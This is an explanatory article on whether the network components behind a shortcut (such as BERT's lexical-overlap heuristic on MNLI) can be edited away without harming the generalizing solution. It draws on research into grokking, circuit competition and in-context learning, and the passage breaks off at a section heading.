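# Changing only the components that separate a generalizing solution from a shortcut

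## What differs inside a network between a shortcut and a generalizing solution?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that predicts the right answer on the training data but fails when a coincidental pattern in that data no longer holds. A generalizing solution stays correct on inputs where the shortcut fails. For example, a neural network might be trained to sort photographs into water birds and land birds. If nearly all the water birds in its training photographs have water behind them, the network can score well by using either the bird or the background. The two rules give different answers only when the background doesn't match the bird, as in a photograph of a duck in a field.

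A developer who finds that a network classifies birds by their background can train it again on better data or change only the parts of the network that produce the shortcut. The second option assumes that such parts exist, and they may not. A rule about backgrounds and a rule about birds both need edges and colours, so the two rules probably share some components. Whether an edit can remove one rule and spare the other depends on how many components they share and on which rule uses each of the remaining ones.

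### Sentence entailment as a test case

Much of the research on this question uses natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The usual training set is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), with 392,702 sentence pairs. One pair has the premise "You outwitted me", the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me" and the label "contradiction".

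A competent reader judges whether a premise entails a hypothesis by what the sentences mean. A much simpler rule is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This rule correctly labels "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer" as entailment, but it gives the same label to "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", where the roles are swapped. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, called this rule the lexical overlap heuristic and found that 2,158 MNLI training pairs support it and 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261 pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a network can get them right by adding a second simple rule about negation while keeping the first. That leaves at most 128 pairs, about 0.03 percent of the training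 set, as evidence against the shortcut.

To find out which rule a model had learned, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set of 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates. It covers lexical overlap and two narrower heuristics, one assuming that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words and the other that it entails any complete clause or phrase within it. Each heuristic is right on half of its templates and wrong on the other half, so a model that follows the heuristics will always answer "entailment" and score near 100% on one half and near 0% on the other. Four models that did well on MNLI behaved roughly like this. The best of them was BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text and that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on MNLI. It scored 0% on pairs in which the subject and object were exchanged.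 Expert human annotators scored 97% on a sample of HANS.

A network that follows a shortcut may already contain much of what the generalizing solution needs. Earlier tests had found pretrained BERT good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. Although BERT failed after fine-tuning on MNLI, McCoy and colleagues concluded that it probably still had this information, and that MNLI had not made clear how the information bears on entailment.

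Chance also affects how well a model generalizes. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's own development set. On the HANS pairs with exchanged subject and object, they scored between 0% and 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. In-distribution accuracy (accuracy on test data drawn like the training data) revealed almost none of this spread in out-of-distribution accuracy (accuracy on test data built to differ from the training data).

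Small transformers that learn English question formation can differ even more sharply across random seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained them from scratch on questions that fit both a rule about sentence structure and a superficial rule about word order, using 80 seeds per setting. In one setting, most of the six-layer models scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, and some scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule systematically.

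Recent papers still find the MNLI shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a BERT model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs whose words overlap without entailment, with a spread of 9.8 points across runs. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), newer LLaMA and Qwen models got 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, below the 50% expected from guessing. However, those models were trained on only a small part of MNLI, and a small training set favours simple rules.

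### Why the simple rule tends to win

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules first, and sometimes to learn nothing else. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured it with images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the class. They then replaced one half at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Performance fell to chance when they replaced the digits but did not change when they replaced the photographs, which showed that the networks relied only on the digit.

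*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), however, looks for features in the leading ranks of networks trained on the same task and finds that they generally do pick up on the photograph. As with BERT's grammar, a network may represent a feature without using it in its answers.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference as a matter of cost. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A candidate rule *p* costs

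total cost = L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's mistakes and misplaced confidence add. The shortcut has a small L and a larger D; in the standard case the generalizing solution has the reverse. Setting the two totals equal gives the amount of data at which the better rule starts to pay:

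N = (L(generalizing) − L(shortcut)) / (D(shortcut) − D(generalizing))

If the generalizing solution takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.01 bits per example, it gives the shorter total description after 200,000 examples. On this account, the saving per example is too small on MNLI because so few pairs penalize the overlap rule. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured digits, where networks switched from one feature to another as the theory predicted. A shortcut is usually the simpler rule, but they also describe the opposite case, in which the unreliable cues are more complicated and additional data eventually draws the network away from a robust rule.

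Simplicity can also be defined by the number of components a solution needs. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) calls a solution simple if a network can express it with few units, such as neurons or attention heads. Any point where training can come to rest in a narrow network has a counterpart in a wider one, usually a saddle, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss can still decrease in some direction. Training can therefore stall while a large network behaves like a small one, then resume as the network begins to use one more effective unit. This suggests that a complex solution may grow out of the simple one before it and keep its parts, but the detailed analysis covers two-layer networks far simpler than BERT.

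### The parts of a transformer

BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of every layer so far.

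Two sorts of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token *i*, a head works in three steps:

1. It computes a value vector for every token *j*, v_j = W_V x_j, from that token's residual stream x_j.
2. It takes a weighted sum of these, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where the weight A_ij sets how much token *i* receives from token *j*.
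3. It multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream of token *i*.

An attention head that links "doctor" in the hypothesis to "doctor" in the premise carries over the information that the word occurs in both, which the overlap rule depends on. The other type of layer, the MLP layer, consists of artificial neurons and transforms each token's vector separately.

A component is any part of a network that researchers can change on its own: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a direction in activation space. A direction is a vector that represents a concept and that researchers can add to the activations or project out of them. A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform a particular computation.

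Ablating a component means replacing its output with zero or, in mean ablation, with its average value. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) applies mean ablation to BERT's attention heads, taking the average over the training data. This removes only the part of a head's output that varies with the input and keeps the constant part, which later layers may rely on.

The heads in a layer add their outputs together, so the direct effect of ablating one head is to remove one term from the sum. But later layers also use that head's output, some of them perhaps for quite different purposes, so ablating it may also disrupt other computations.

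### Four layouts

S is the set of components the shortcut uses, and G is the set the generalizing solution uses. The two sets can relate in four ways.

| Layout | Relation of S and G | Effect of removing all of S |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | No component in common | The shortcut goes and the generalizing solution stays |
| Contained | S lies wholly inside G | Both go |
| Partly shared | A common part, plus components on each side that compete over the answer | Both go, because the common part goes |
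| Spread out | Both use nearly the whole network | The network stops working |

An edit depends on the differentiating components, which are those that only one of the two solutions uses. In the separate layout, every component in S is differentiating, so finding the shortcut is enough. In the contained layout, the only differentiating components belong to the generalizing solution, and removing them damages that solution while leaving the shortcut intact.

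When the shortcut and the generalizing solution share some components, an edit should target only the components specific to the shortcut. Suppose some heads match words between the two sentences. One later head raises the score for "entailment" with each match, and another compares who did what to whom and lowers the score when the roles differ. Both solutions need the matching heads, but removing only the first later head disables the shortcut and leaves the generalizing solution intact.

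When the shortcut and the generalizing solution are both spread across the whole network, removing a few heads weakens both to some degree. They may still be fairly separate at a finer scale than whole heads. One head can write along several directions, so two solutions that share every head may use different directions within them.

The layout found in one trained network may also not apply to another. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares copies of Pythia-14M, a small language model, trained from different random starting weights. Their ability to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words developed very similarly, but the attention heads that mattered most for it were in different layers in different copies.

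### Two toy models

Arithmetic shows how differently the same edit can turn out. Both models below compute a score and predict "entailed" when the score is positive.

The first has the separate layout:

score = s + g

The shortcut supplies s, which is +2 if all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise and −2 otherwise. The generalizing solution supplies g, which is +1 if the sentence structure supports entailment and −1 otherwise. The shortcut has the larger weight, so it determines the output whenever s and g have opposite signs.

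| Pair | s | g | Score | Score without s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words overlap, entailed | +2 | +1 | +3, right | +1, right |
| Words overlap, roles swapped | +2 | −1 | +1, wrong | −1, right |
| Other words, entailed | −2 | +1 | −1, wrong | +1, right |
| Other words, not entailed | −2 | −1 | −3, right | −1, right |

Setting s to zero fixes both kinds of error without making anything else worse. The network already contained the correct rule, but the shortcut overrode it.

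Even with this layout, the method of ablation matters. If words overlap in 90% of the training pairs, the average of s is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = +1.6. Mean ablation replaces s with this average, so the score is always +2.6 or +0.6 and the model calls every pair entailed. The layout would allow a clean edit, but mean ablation also requires correcting the threshold.

The second model has the contained layout, the one for which Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence in BERT:

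score = c − 2ov

The term c is a coarse measure of overlap, +1 if the words overlap and −1 if they do not. The overlap heads match each word of the hypothesis with its copy in the premise, and o is 1 if they fire and 0 otherwise. The term v is 1 if the roles are swapped and 0 otherwise. The model multiplies o by v because it can compare the doctor's role in the two sentences only after finding the doctor in both. The shortcut consists of c and the overlap heads it depends on, and the generalizing solution adds the role check, v.

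For the swapped pair about the doctor and the president, c, o and v are all 1, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1, which is correct. Suppose an experimenter notices that the overlap heads respond to repeated words, mistakes them for the source of the shortcut, and sets o to zero. Other components still supply c, so the score becomes +1, which is wrong. On ordinary pairs v is 0, so the second term is 0 and the score equals c with or without the change. In-distribution accuracy therefore stays the same, even though the model has lost its only means of handling swapped roles.

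Removing c instead produces a more misleading result. The swapped pair then scores −2, which is correct, but every ordinary pair scores 0, and the model labels nothing as entailed. The model would look completely fixed if tested only on the non-entailed half of HANS, but testing it on the entailed half would reveal the failure.

Removing components does not help the second model. But if training had left the role check too weak, with a weight of 0.5 instead of 2, the swapped pair would score 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and the model would fail exactly as a pure shortcut does. The fix would be to raise that weight to 1 or more and leave the overlap heads unchanged.

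## Do the shortcut and the generalizing solution sit in separate circuits?

Small networks that learn arithmetic provide the clearest evidence for separate circuits. In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 113, the answer to 100 + 20 is 7. The network can get its training examples right by memorizing each answer or by learning to add. Memorizing is an extreme shortcut, since it works on every training example and almost nothing else. Researchers like the task because they know the exact rule and can search a network's weights for it.

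### Memorizing first, generalizing later

Many networks learn the shortcut first and the generalizing solution later. Training accuracy reaches 100% early while test accuracy stays low. After many more passes through the same data, test accuracy climbs quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking."

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers below 113, then worked out from its weights how the finished network adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. The score it gives a candidate answer *c* is close to a weighted sum of waves:

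score(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

All the waves peak together when *c* is the right answer and largely cancel for other values of *c*. The network used only five frequencies *k*. Nanda and colleagues found that removing those five from the network's output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others instead improved it slightly.

They could then follow the two solutions separately through training. To see how much the network relied on memorization, they removed the five frequencies and measured its training loss (its error on the training data). For the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the data, this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorizing. Over the next 8,000 epochs it rose while the ordinary loss stayed low, which means the network was increasingly getting its training answers from the rule. Test accuracy jumped only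 after that, as the network shed the memorized answers. So for thousands of epochs the network contained a working rule that memorization outweighed, much like the first toy model above.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the two solutions in individual neurons. Their networks had 1,000 hidden neurons and learned sparse parity. In this task, the input is a list of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, whose positions the network has to discover. They measured the number of neurons in the smallest subnetwork that still gives the same answers as the whole network, which they found by pruning neurons in order of incoming weight size, smallest first.

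Effective size fell by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. Three of the five runs ended with six neurons and the other two with eight. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of three signs its own neuron, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a solution with six. The neurons that remained had been nearly inactive during memorization. Their weights then grew quickly while those of the other neurons shrank. Merrill and colleagues concluded that two largely distinct subnetworks compete, a dense one that dominates early and a sparse one that takes over later.

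Even before grokking, the network does a little more than memorize. When Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on addition, its test accuracy at that stage matched the share of test pairs it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling the sum from the training data.

It isn't obvious why training should replace a solution that already gets every training example right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

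total loss = prediction error + λ · ½‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, but a circuit that adds doesn't. Above some critical number of examples, the adding circuit is therefore more efficient, and training gradually shifts weight to it from the memorizing circuit. Generalization is delayed because the network learns to add more slowly than it memorizes. Marty and colleagues' compression theory has a similar crossover, with description length in place of weight size.

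The theory predicts that a network that has already learned to add will lose the ability if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues tried this, and test accuracy dropped from 100% to near zero when the remaining training set was below a threshold size. As predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the threshold. They also trained 200 networks on datasets near the critical size, and at least 6 settled at a middling test accuracy, apparently with both circuits active. They acknowledge that the theory is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay.

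These experiments show competition, but they don't show where in the network the competing circuits are. Varma and colleagues measured how efficiently networks trained on random labels memorize, and how efficiently networks that had learned only to add do addition. Their simulation of grokking sums the outputs of two fixed lookup tables, so it assumes the circuits are separate. Two circuits could compete for weight while using the same neurons.

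### Pruning the memorizing neurons

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) tried to remove one circuit and keep the other in networks that had to memorize and generalize at once. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of all pairs of numbers below 97, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still scored close to 100% on the test pairs.

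A neuron that takes part in the addition rule has weights that rise and fall in a regular wave, so Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by how strongly a single frequency dominates its weights. The score is called the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σ_k |w_k|⁴ / (Σ_k |w_k|²)²

where w_k is the strength of frequency *k* in a set of the neuron's weights. The ratio is high when one frequency dominates and close to 1/97 when all are equally strong. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores.

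Doshi and colleagues then pruned the neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest scores, the network stopped giving the memorized wrong answers but stayed accurate on the test pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs. When they started with the highest scores, it lost the ability to add but still gave the memorized wrong answers. Both results are as expected if memorization and addition rely on separate neurons. However, test accuracy was already near 100% before any pruning, so the experiment shows that pruning can remove memorization, but not that it can recover a rule that memorization has suppressed.

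Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, tested that harder case in wider networks with a different activation function. Up to 80% of the training answers were wrong, which was enough to ruin test accuracy. Pruning the neurons with low scores helped when few answers were wrong, but recovered only part of the lost accuracy when many were.

Liu and Lu got much better results with a finer edit than with removing whole neurons. They kept the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights, kept the same frequency in its input weights, and deleted everything else. Even with 80% of the training answers wrong, the edited network scored nearly 100% on the test pairs, so the network had already learned to add before the edit. Pruning neurons before filtering the frequencies gave a worse result than filtering the full network, so the pruned neurons must have held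 useful parts of the rule.

The two solutions were therefore spread out across neurons but nearly separate across frequencies. Finding the right frequencies required knowing in advance what an addition circuit looks like. In a transformer, a cruder filter that kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output weights raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong answers the network reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

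Memorization can also build on the generalizing solution. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers and to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which a model can answer by finding Adam's mentor and then that person's crush. About 5% of the labels in each task were wrong. In both tasks, the models first answered even the mislabelled training questions correctly, then memorized the wrong labels.

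After memorizing the mislabelled sums, the addition model still computed the correct answer before outputting the wrong one. Du and colleagues decoded each layer's residual stream as though it were the last layer's. At the third of the four layers, they could read off the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. At the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

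For the questions about people, the researchers traced the circuit behind each kind of answer and found that the generalizing circuit appeared to lie inside the memorizing one. They then removed all linearly readable information about the intermediate person, here Adam's mentor. This harmed correct reasoning more than memorization, but it still harmed memorization substantially, which wouldn't happen if the model simply looked up the memorized answer.

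This reverses the contained layout from the previous section, so G is inside S. Removing everything the memorized answers depend on would also destroy the reasoning, but removing only the late components that replace the correct answer might leave the reasoning intact.

### What a falling effective size can mean

Merrill and colleagues also cited the drop in effective size as evidence for a separate circuit. The competing-circuits account remains popular, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still uses it to explain grokking. But several recent experiments suggest that size is weak evidence of whether two circuits are separate.

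To begin with, a generalizing circuit doesn't have to be small. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and measured how evenly the work was spread over the 256 neurons of the first hidden layer. If a_j is the size of neuron *j*'s outgoing weights, then

effective number of neurons = (Σ_j a_j)² / Σ_j a_j²

The effective number of neurons equals 256 if all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has any. With a standard training method, the networks had about 154 effective neurons. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the learning signal so that it was equally strong for every neuron. The networks learned the same wave-based algorithm but had about 254 effective neurons, and test accuracy was slightly lower, at 97.6% instead of 99.8%. The wider circuits also held up better when neurons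 were deleted at random. The damage from an ablation may therefore depend on the training method as well as the algorithm.

A falling count may also reflect growing confidence. As training continues, the gap between the score of the right answer and the next-highest score widens, so researchers can remove more of the network before any answer changes. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) raises this problem for counts of the directions a network needs and, after correcting for it, concludes that compression is a sign of grokking rather than its cause. The problem probably applies to Merrill and colleagues' count of neurons too, since they also checked only whether the answers stayed the same.

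A circuit can also shrink without a competing circuit. *MINAR* (2026) studies a network that learns the Bellman-Ford algorithm for finding shortest paths. The network generalized almost immediately, and its circuit then shrank for thousands of epochs under a penalty on the network's weights. The parameters the circuit lost had earlier been a necessary part of it. By contrast, Bhaskar and colleagues found that BERT's effective size rises as it learns to generalize.

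Some researchers doubt that grokking involves competing circuits, and the term may cover several different processes. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers follow the same reasoning paths whether or not they have grokked, and that grokking only brings memorized facts into existing circuits. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces the sudden late improvement in a linear network that cannot memorize its training data.

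### Two strategies for labelling a character

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) identifies which layers two competing strategies share in a network that reads handwritten characters. The network is a transformer with two attention layers, 8 heads in each, and no MLP layers. Its training data contained 12,800 classes of character, each with 20 drawings and a fixed label.

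Each training example shows two labelled drawings, called the context, followed by an unlabelled drawing, called the query. One of the two context drawings always belongs to the same class as the query. Suppose the context is a drawing of character K with label 7 and a drawing of character R with label 12, and the query is another drawing of K. The network can find the answer, 7, in two ways:

- In-context learning: find the context drawing that resembles the query and copy the label next to it.
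- The stored-label strategy: remember from training that K has label 7, find a 7 in the context and copy it.

Singh and colleagues call the second strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. It uses knowledge stored in the weights, but it works only if the right label appears in the context. Both strategies give the right answer on all the training data, so the researchers needed altered examples to tell them apart.

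| Altered context | In-context learning | Stored-label strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are replaced with 0 and 1 | Right | Guesses |
| The right label is present, but beside a drawing of another class | Guesses | Right |
| The two labels are swapped | Follows the context | Follows the training labels |

If the labels change, in-context learning is the generalizing solution and the stored-label strategy is the shortcut. The roles would reverse if the labels never changed but the context contained no similar drawing.

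In-context learning came first. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and over that period the network came to rely less on in-context learning and more on stored labels. By the end it was right on 98.7% of the examples in the table's second row, and when the labels were swapped it gave the label from training instead of the one in the context.

### How both strategies use the same heads

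In-context learning of this kind usually depends on induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head predicts B. The mechanism needs two layers:

1. In the first layer, a head at each label attends to the token just before it. This copies information about the drawing of K into the residual stream of the label 7.
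2. In the second layer, the induction head at the query attends to the label that carries information about a similar drawing.
3. The same head copies that label to the output.

Singh and colleagues found that the stored-label strategy changes only the first step. The first-layer heads at the label 7 now attend to the label itself instead of the drawing before it. These heads probably turn the label into a representation of a typical K, although the researchers could not confirm this directly. The second-layer heads still match the query against the labels and copy the best match.

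To test this, Singh and colleagues swapped weights between checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages of training. They first replaced the second layer and output weights in every earlier checkpoint with those from the end of training. Except for checkpoints from before the second-layer heads had formed, each one behaved almost exactly as it had with its own weights. A second layer from a network that relied on stored labels therefore worked as well for in-context learning as the earlier layer it replaced.

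In the reverse test, they froze the first layer and the input embedding at a chosen checkpoint and let the second layer keep changing as it had in training. The network's behaviour stayed as it was at that checkpoint, so the change of strategy had happened almost entirely in the first layer.

The first layer is therefore the component that separates the two strategies. Restoring its earlier weights, along with those of the input embedding, brings back in-context learning in the finished network without changing the second layer. Both strategies use second-layer heads to match the query and copy the label, so removing those heads would damage both, even though in-context learning and stored labels compete to determine the output.

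Deleting the first layer would also be a poor edit, because both strategies depend on it, though for different things. Attention heads determine where to attend by comparing a vector computed from the current token with a key vector computed from each other token. When Singh and colleagues blocked the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys in the fully trained network, accuracy on the stored-label test fell from 98.7% to 57.5% (chance is 50%). Blocking its contribution to the second layer's value vectors reduced accuracy to 59.3%.

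Singh and colleagues also identified three first-layer heads that in-context learning depended on. When they ablated these heads in checkpoints with strong in-context learning, it fell to chance. But when they retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off throughout, in-context learning still appeared, only slightly later, evidently because other heads performed the same function.

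They then stopped every first-layer head from attending to the previous token. In-context learning never appeared, and the stored-label strategy developed almost as usual. So while a network is still learning, blocking a function may work even when removing the heads that perform it does not.

### Why the losing strategy appears at all

In-context learning emerges first, even though training eventually favours stored labels. Singh and colleagues suspected that this happens because the two strategies help each other through the second layer. They trained a network on data in which labels changed from one example to the next, so that only in-context learning could work. Without help from the stored-label strategy, learning stalled. When they supplied the second-layer and output weights from the end of the original run and clamped them (kept them fixed), the network learned quickly.

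Those weights came from a network that had once used in-context learning and might have kept traces of it. For a stricter test, Singh and colleagues trained another network on data that only the stored-label strategy could solve. They took its second layer and output weights at various points in training, clamped them in new networks and trained the rest on data that required in-context learning. In-context learning emerged with weights taken after about 9.8 million to 31.5 million training sequences. Earlier weights hadn't developed enough to help, and later ones had probably become too specialized.

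Whether two strategies share a component can thus depend on the training history. The second layer could still be used for in-context learning at the end of the original run, where the data permitted both strategies, but it lost that flexibility when the data permitted only one strategy.

The stored-label strategy can also block in-context learning. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the run that had learned only stored labels and continued training them on the original data. Early checkpoints learned in context for a time, but checkpoints in which the stored-label strategy had fully formed never did, even though the data now allowed it. In-context learning also failed to appear in a network trained from scratch on only 1,600 classes with 5 drawings each, perhaps because the network learned so few labels too quickly.

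*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also describes a race between memorization and in-context learning. If a network learns to choose between two subcircuits faster than it learns the subcircuits themselves, a small early lead can decide which one it uses, even if the other would have become more accurate. In the experiments, nearly every network either developed an induction head or memorized.

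### A loss function with shared parts

Singh and colleagues reduced their explanation to a small mathematical model. It learns four vectors, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**, whose correct values are **a\***, **b\***, **c\*** and **d\***. In-context learning uses **a**, **b** and **c**, and the stored-label strategy uses **d**, **b** and **c**. The vectors **b** and **c** therefore represent the shared second layer, and **a** and **d** are the two roles that compete for the first. Training minimizes

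L = (E_context + μ) · E_stored + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

where

E_context = ‖a\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

E_stored = ‖d\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

The symbol ⊗ denotes the tensor product, which contains every product of one entry from each vector. If any vector is zero, so is the product, just as a circuit fails when one of its parts is missing. E_context and E_stored measure how far each strategy is from working correctly.

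Because the two errors are multiplied, success at either strategy lowers the loss. The small constant μ puts in-context learning at a slight disadvantage, because even if E_context falls to zero, the factor in brackets stays at μ and the loss can fall further only if E_stored also falls. The last term penalizes having **a** and **d** large at the same time, since the first layer can't fully play both roles. The strength of this conflict is set by α.

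As an illustration, let all the correct vectors have length 1 and let μ and α both be 0.1, the values Singh and colleagues used. The loss in different states is then:

| State | Loss |
|---|---|
| **b** and **c** correct, **a** and **d** both zero | (1 + 0.1) · 1 + 0 = 1.1 |
| In-context learning only (**a** correct, **d** zero) | (0 + 0.1) · 1 + 0 = 0.1 |
| Both strategies (**a** and **d** correct) | (0 + 0.1) · 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
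| Stored labels only (**a** zero, **d** correct) | (1 + 0.1) · 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Either strategy alone, after setting **b** to zero | (1 + 0.1) · 1 + 0 = 1.1 |

Stored labels alone give the lowest loss, but longer vectors take longer to learn, and Singh and colleagues gave **d** 160 entries and **a** only 20. In their simulations, the model therefore learned **a** first, together with **b** and **c**. As **d** caught up, the conflict term drove **a** back to zero, and in-context learning disappeared as it had in the transformer.

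The last row of the table corresponds to an edit of the second layer. Setting **b** to zero disables whichever strategy the model is using, while setting **a** or **d** to zero affects only one strategy.

In the model, the stored-label strategy also got slightly worse just as in-context learning neared completion, then improved again. Singh and colleagues had not built this in, but when they rechecked the transformer's loss curves, they found the same small bump.

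### Making in-context learning last

The loss function suggests that setting μ to zero could preserve in-context learning without editing any weights. In-context learning alone then also brings the loss to zero, so replacing it would not lower the loss further. In simulations with μ = 0, the faster strategy became dominant and remained so.

Singh and colleagues then looked for a property of the training data that might act like μ. In the original data, the query and the matching context drawing show the same character but are usually different drawings. This puts in-context learning at a disadvantage, because it has to match two drawings that both vary, whereas the stored-label strategy matches a drawing with a fixed label. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the matching context drawing identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so storing labels was no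 easier or harder than before.

With this change, in-context learning persisted. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, the small transformer kept following the context until the end of training, with accuracy approaching 100%. They also tried exact matches in a 12-layer transformer with MLP layers, using eight labelled drawings in each context, three of them identical to the query. In-context learning showed no sign of declining there either, but the larger model changes strategy much more slowly, and even without exact matches it had not fully lost in-context learning by the end of the run.

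## Why did removing shortcut heads destroy generalization in BERT?

BERT is the clearest case of an edit that was meant to remove a shortcut but damaged the generalizing solution. Bhaskar and colleagues switched off three attention heads that match repeated words between the premise and the hypothesis. If those heads had served only the overlap shortcut, the model should have relied on that shortcut less. Instead, it almost completely lost the ability to detect when the subject and object had been swapped, and it labelled nearly all such pairs as entailment.

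Their BERT model had 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. They fine-tuned it on MNLI for five epochs and concentrated on the four types of HANS pair that it learned best. In all four, the premise does not entail the hypothesis:

| Type of pair | Premise | Hypothesis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | The doctor advised the president | The president advised the doctor | 86.7% |
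| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 73.5% |
| Clause after "if" | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The actor ran | 33.0% |
| Clause after a verb | The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted | The tourists shouted | 33.4% |

Accuracy on MNLI levelled off at about 83% early in training, and accuracy on these pairs rose much later. The finished model generalized unusually well compared with the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained, none of which scored above 66.2% on swapped roles. If it had never learned to compare roles, removing the shortcut heads could not have reduced its generalization much.

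### Finding smaller networks inside the model

Before removing particular heads, Bhaskar and colleagues looked for smaller networks inside the model that could do its work. They froze the model's weights and trained a mask, a set of numbers that determines which components stay:

1. Each attention head and each MLP layer gets a mask value *z* between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the component alone, and a value of 0 applies mean ablation.
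2. Gradient descent adjusts the mask values to minimize the loss below.
3. A threshold turns each mask value into exactly 0 or 1.

loss = KL(full model, masked model) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The KL term measures how far the masked model's predicted probabilities are from those of the full model. *s* is the target share of components to remove, and *t* is the share the mask currently removes. Training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase the loss, so the penalty for missing the target grows until the mask meets it.

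The mask values include random noise during training, so different seeds can keep different components. Bhaskar and colleagues ran 12 seeds at each target. The masks could have removed MLP layers but never did, so the subnetworks differed only in their heads.

With a target of 50%, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI. On pairs with a clause after "if", they scored from 4.1% to 50.2%. The best of them beat the full model's 33.0% but scored only 19.5% on swapped roles. Another subnetwork scored 41.4% on swapped roles but 18.0% on "if" clauses. The heads that help with one construction are evidently not all the same as those that help with another.

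With a target of 70%, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI, but almost none generalized to any of the four types. They did slightly better than the full model on HANS pairs that the shortcut gets right. No subnetwork missing more than 30% of the full model's components generalized as well as the full model, so someone who compresses a model and checks it only on MNLI could destroy its generalization without noticing.

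### Nine heads in every subnetwork

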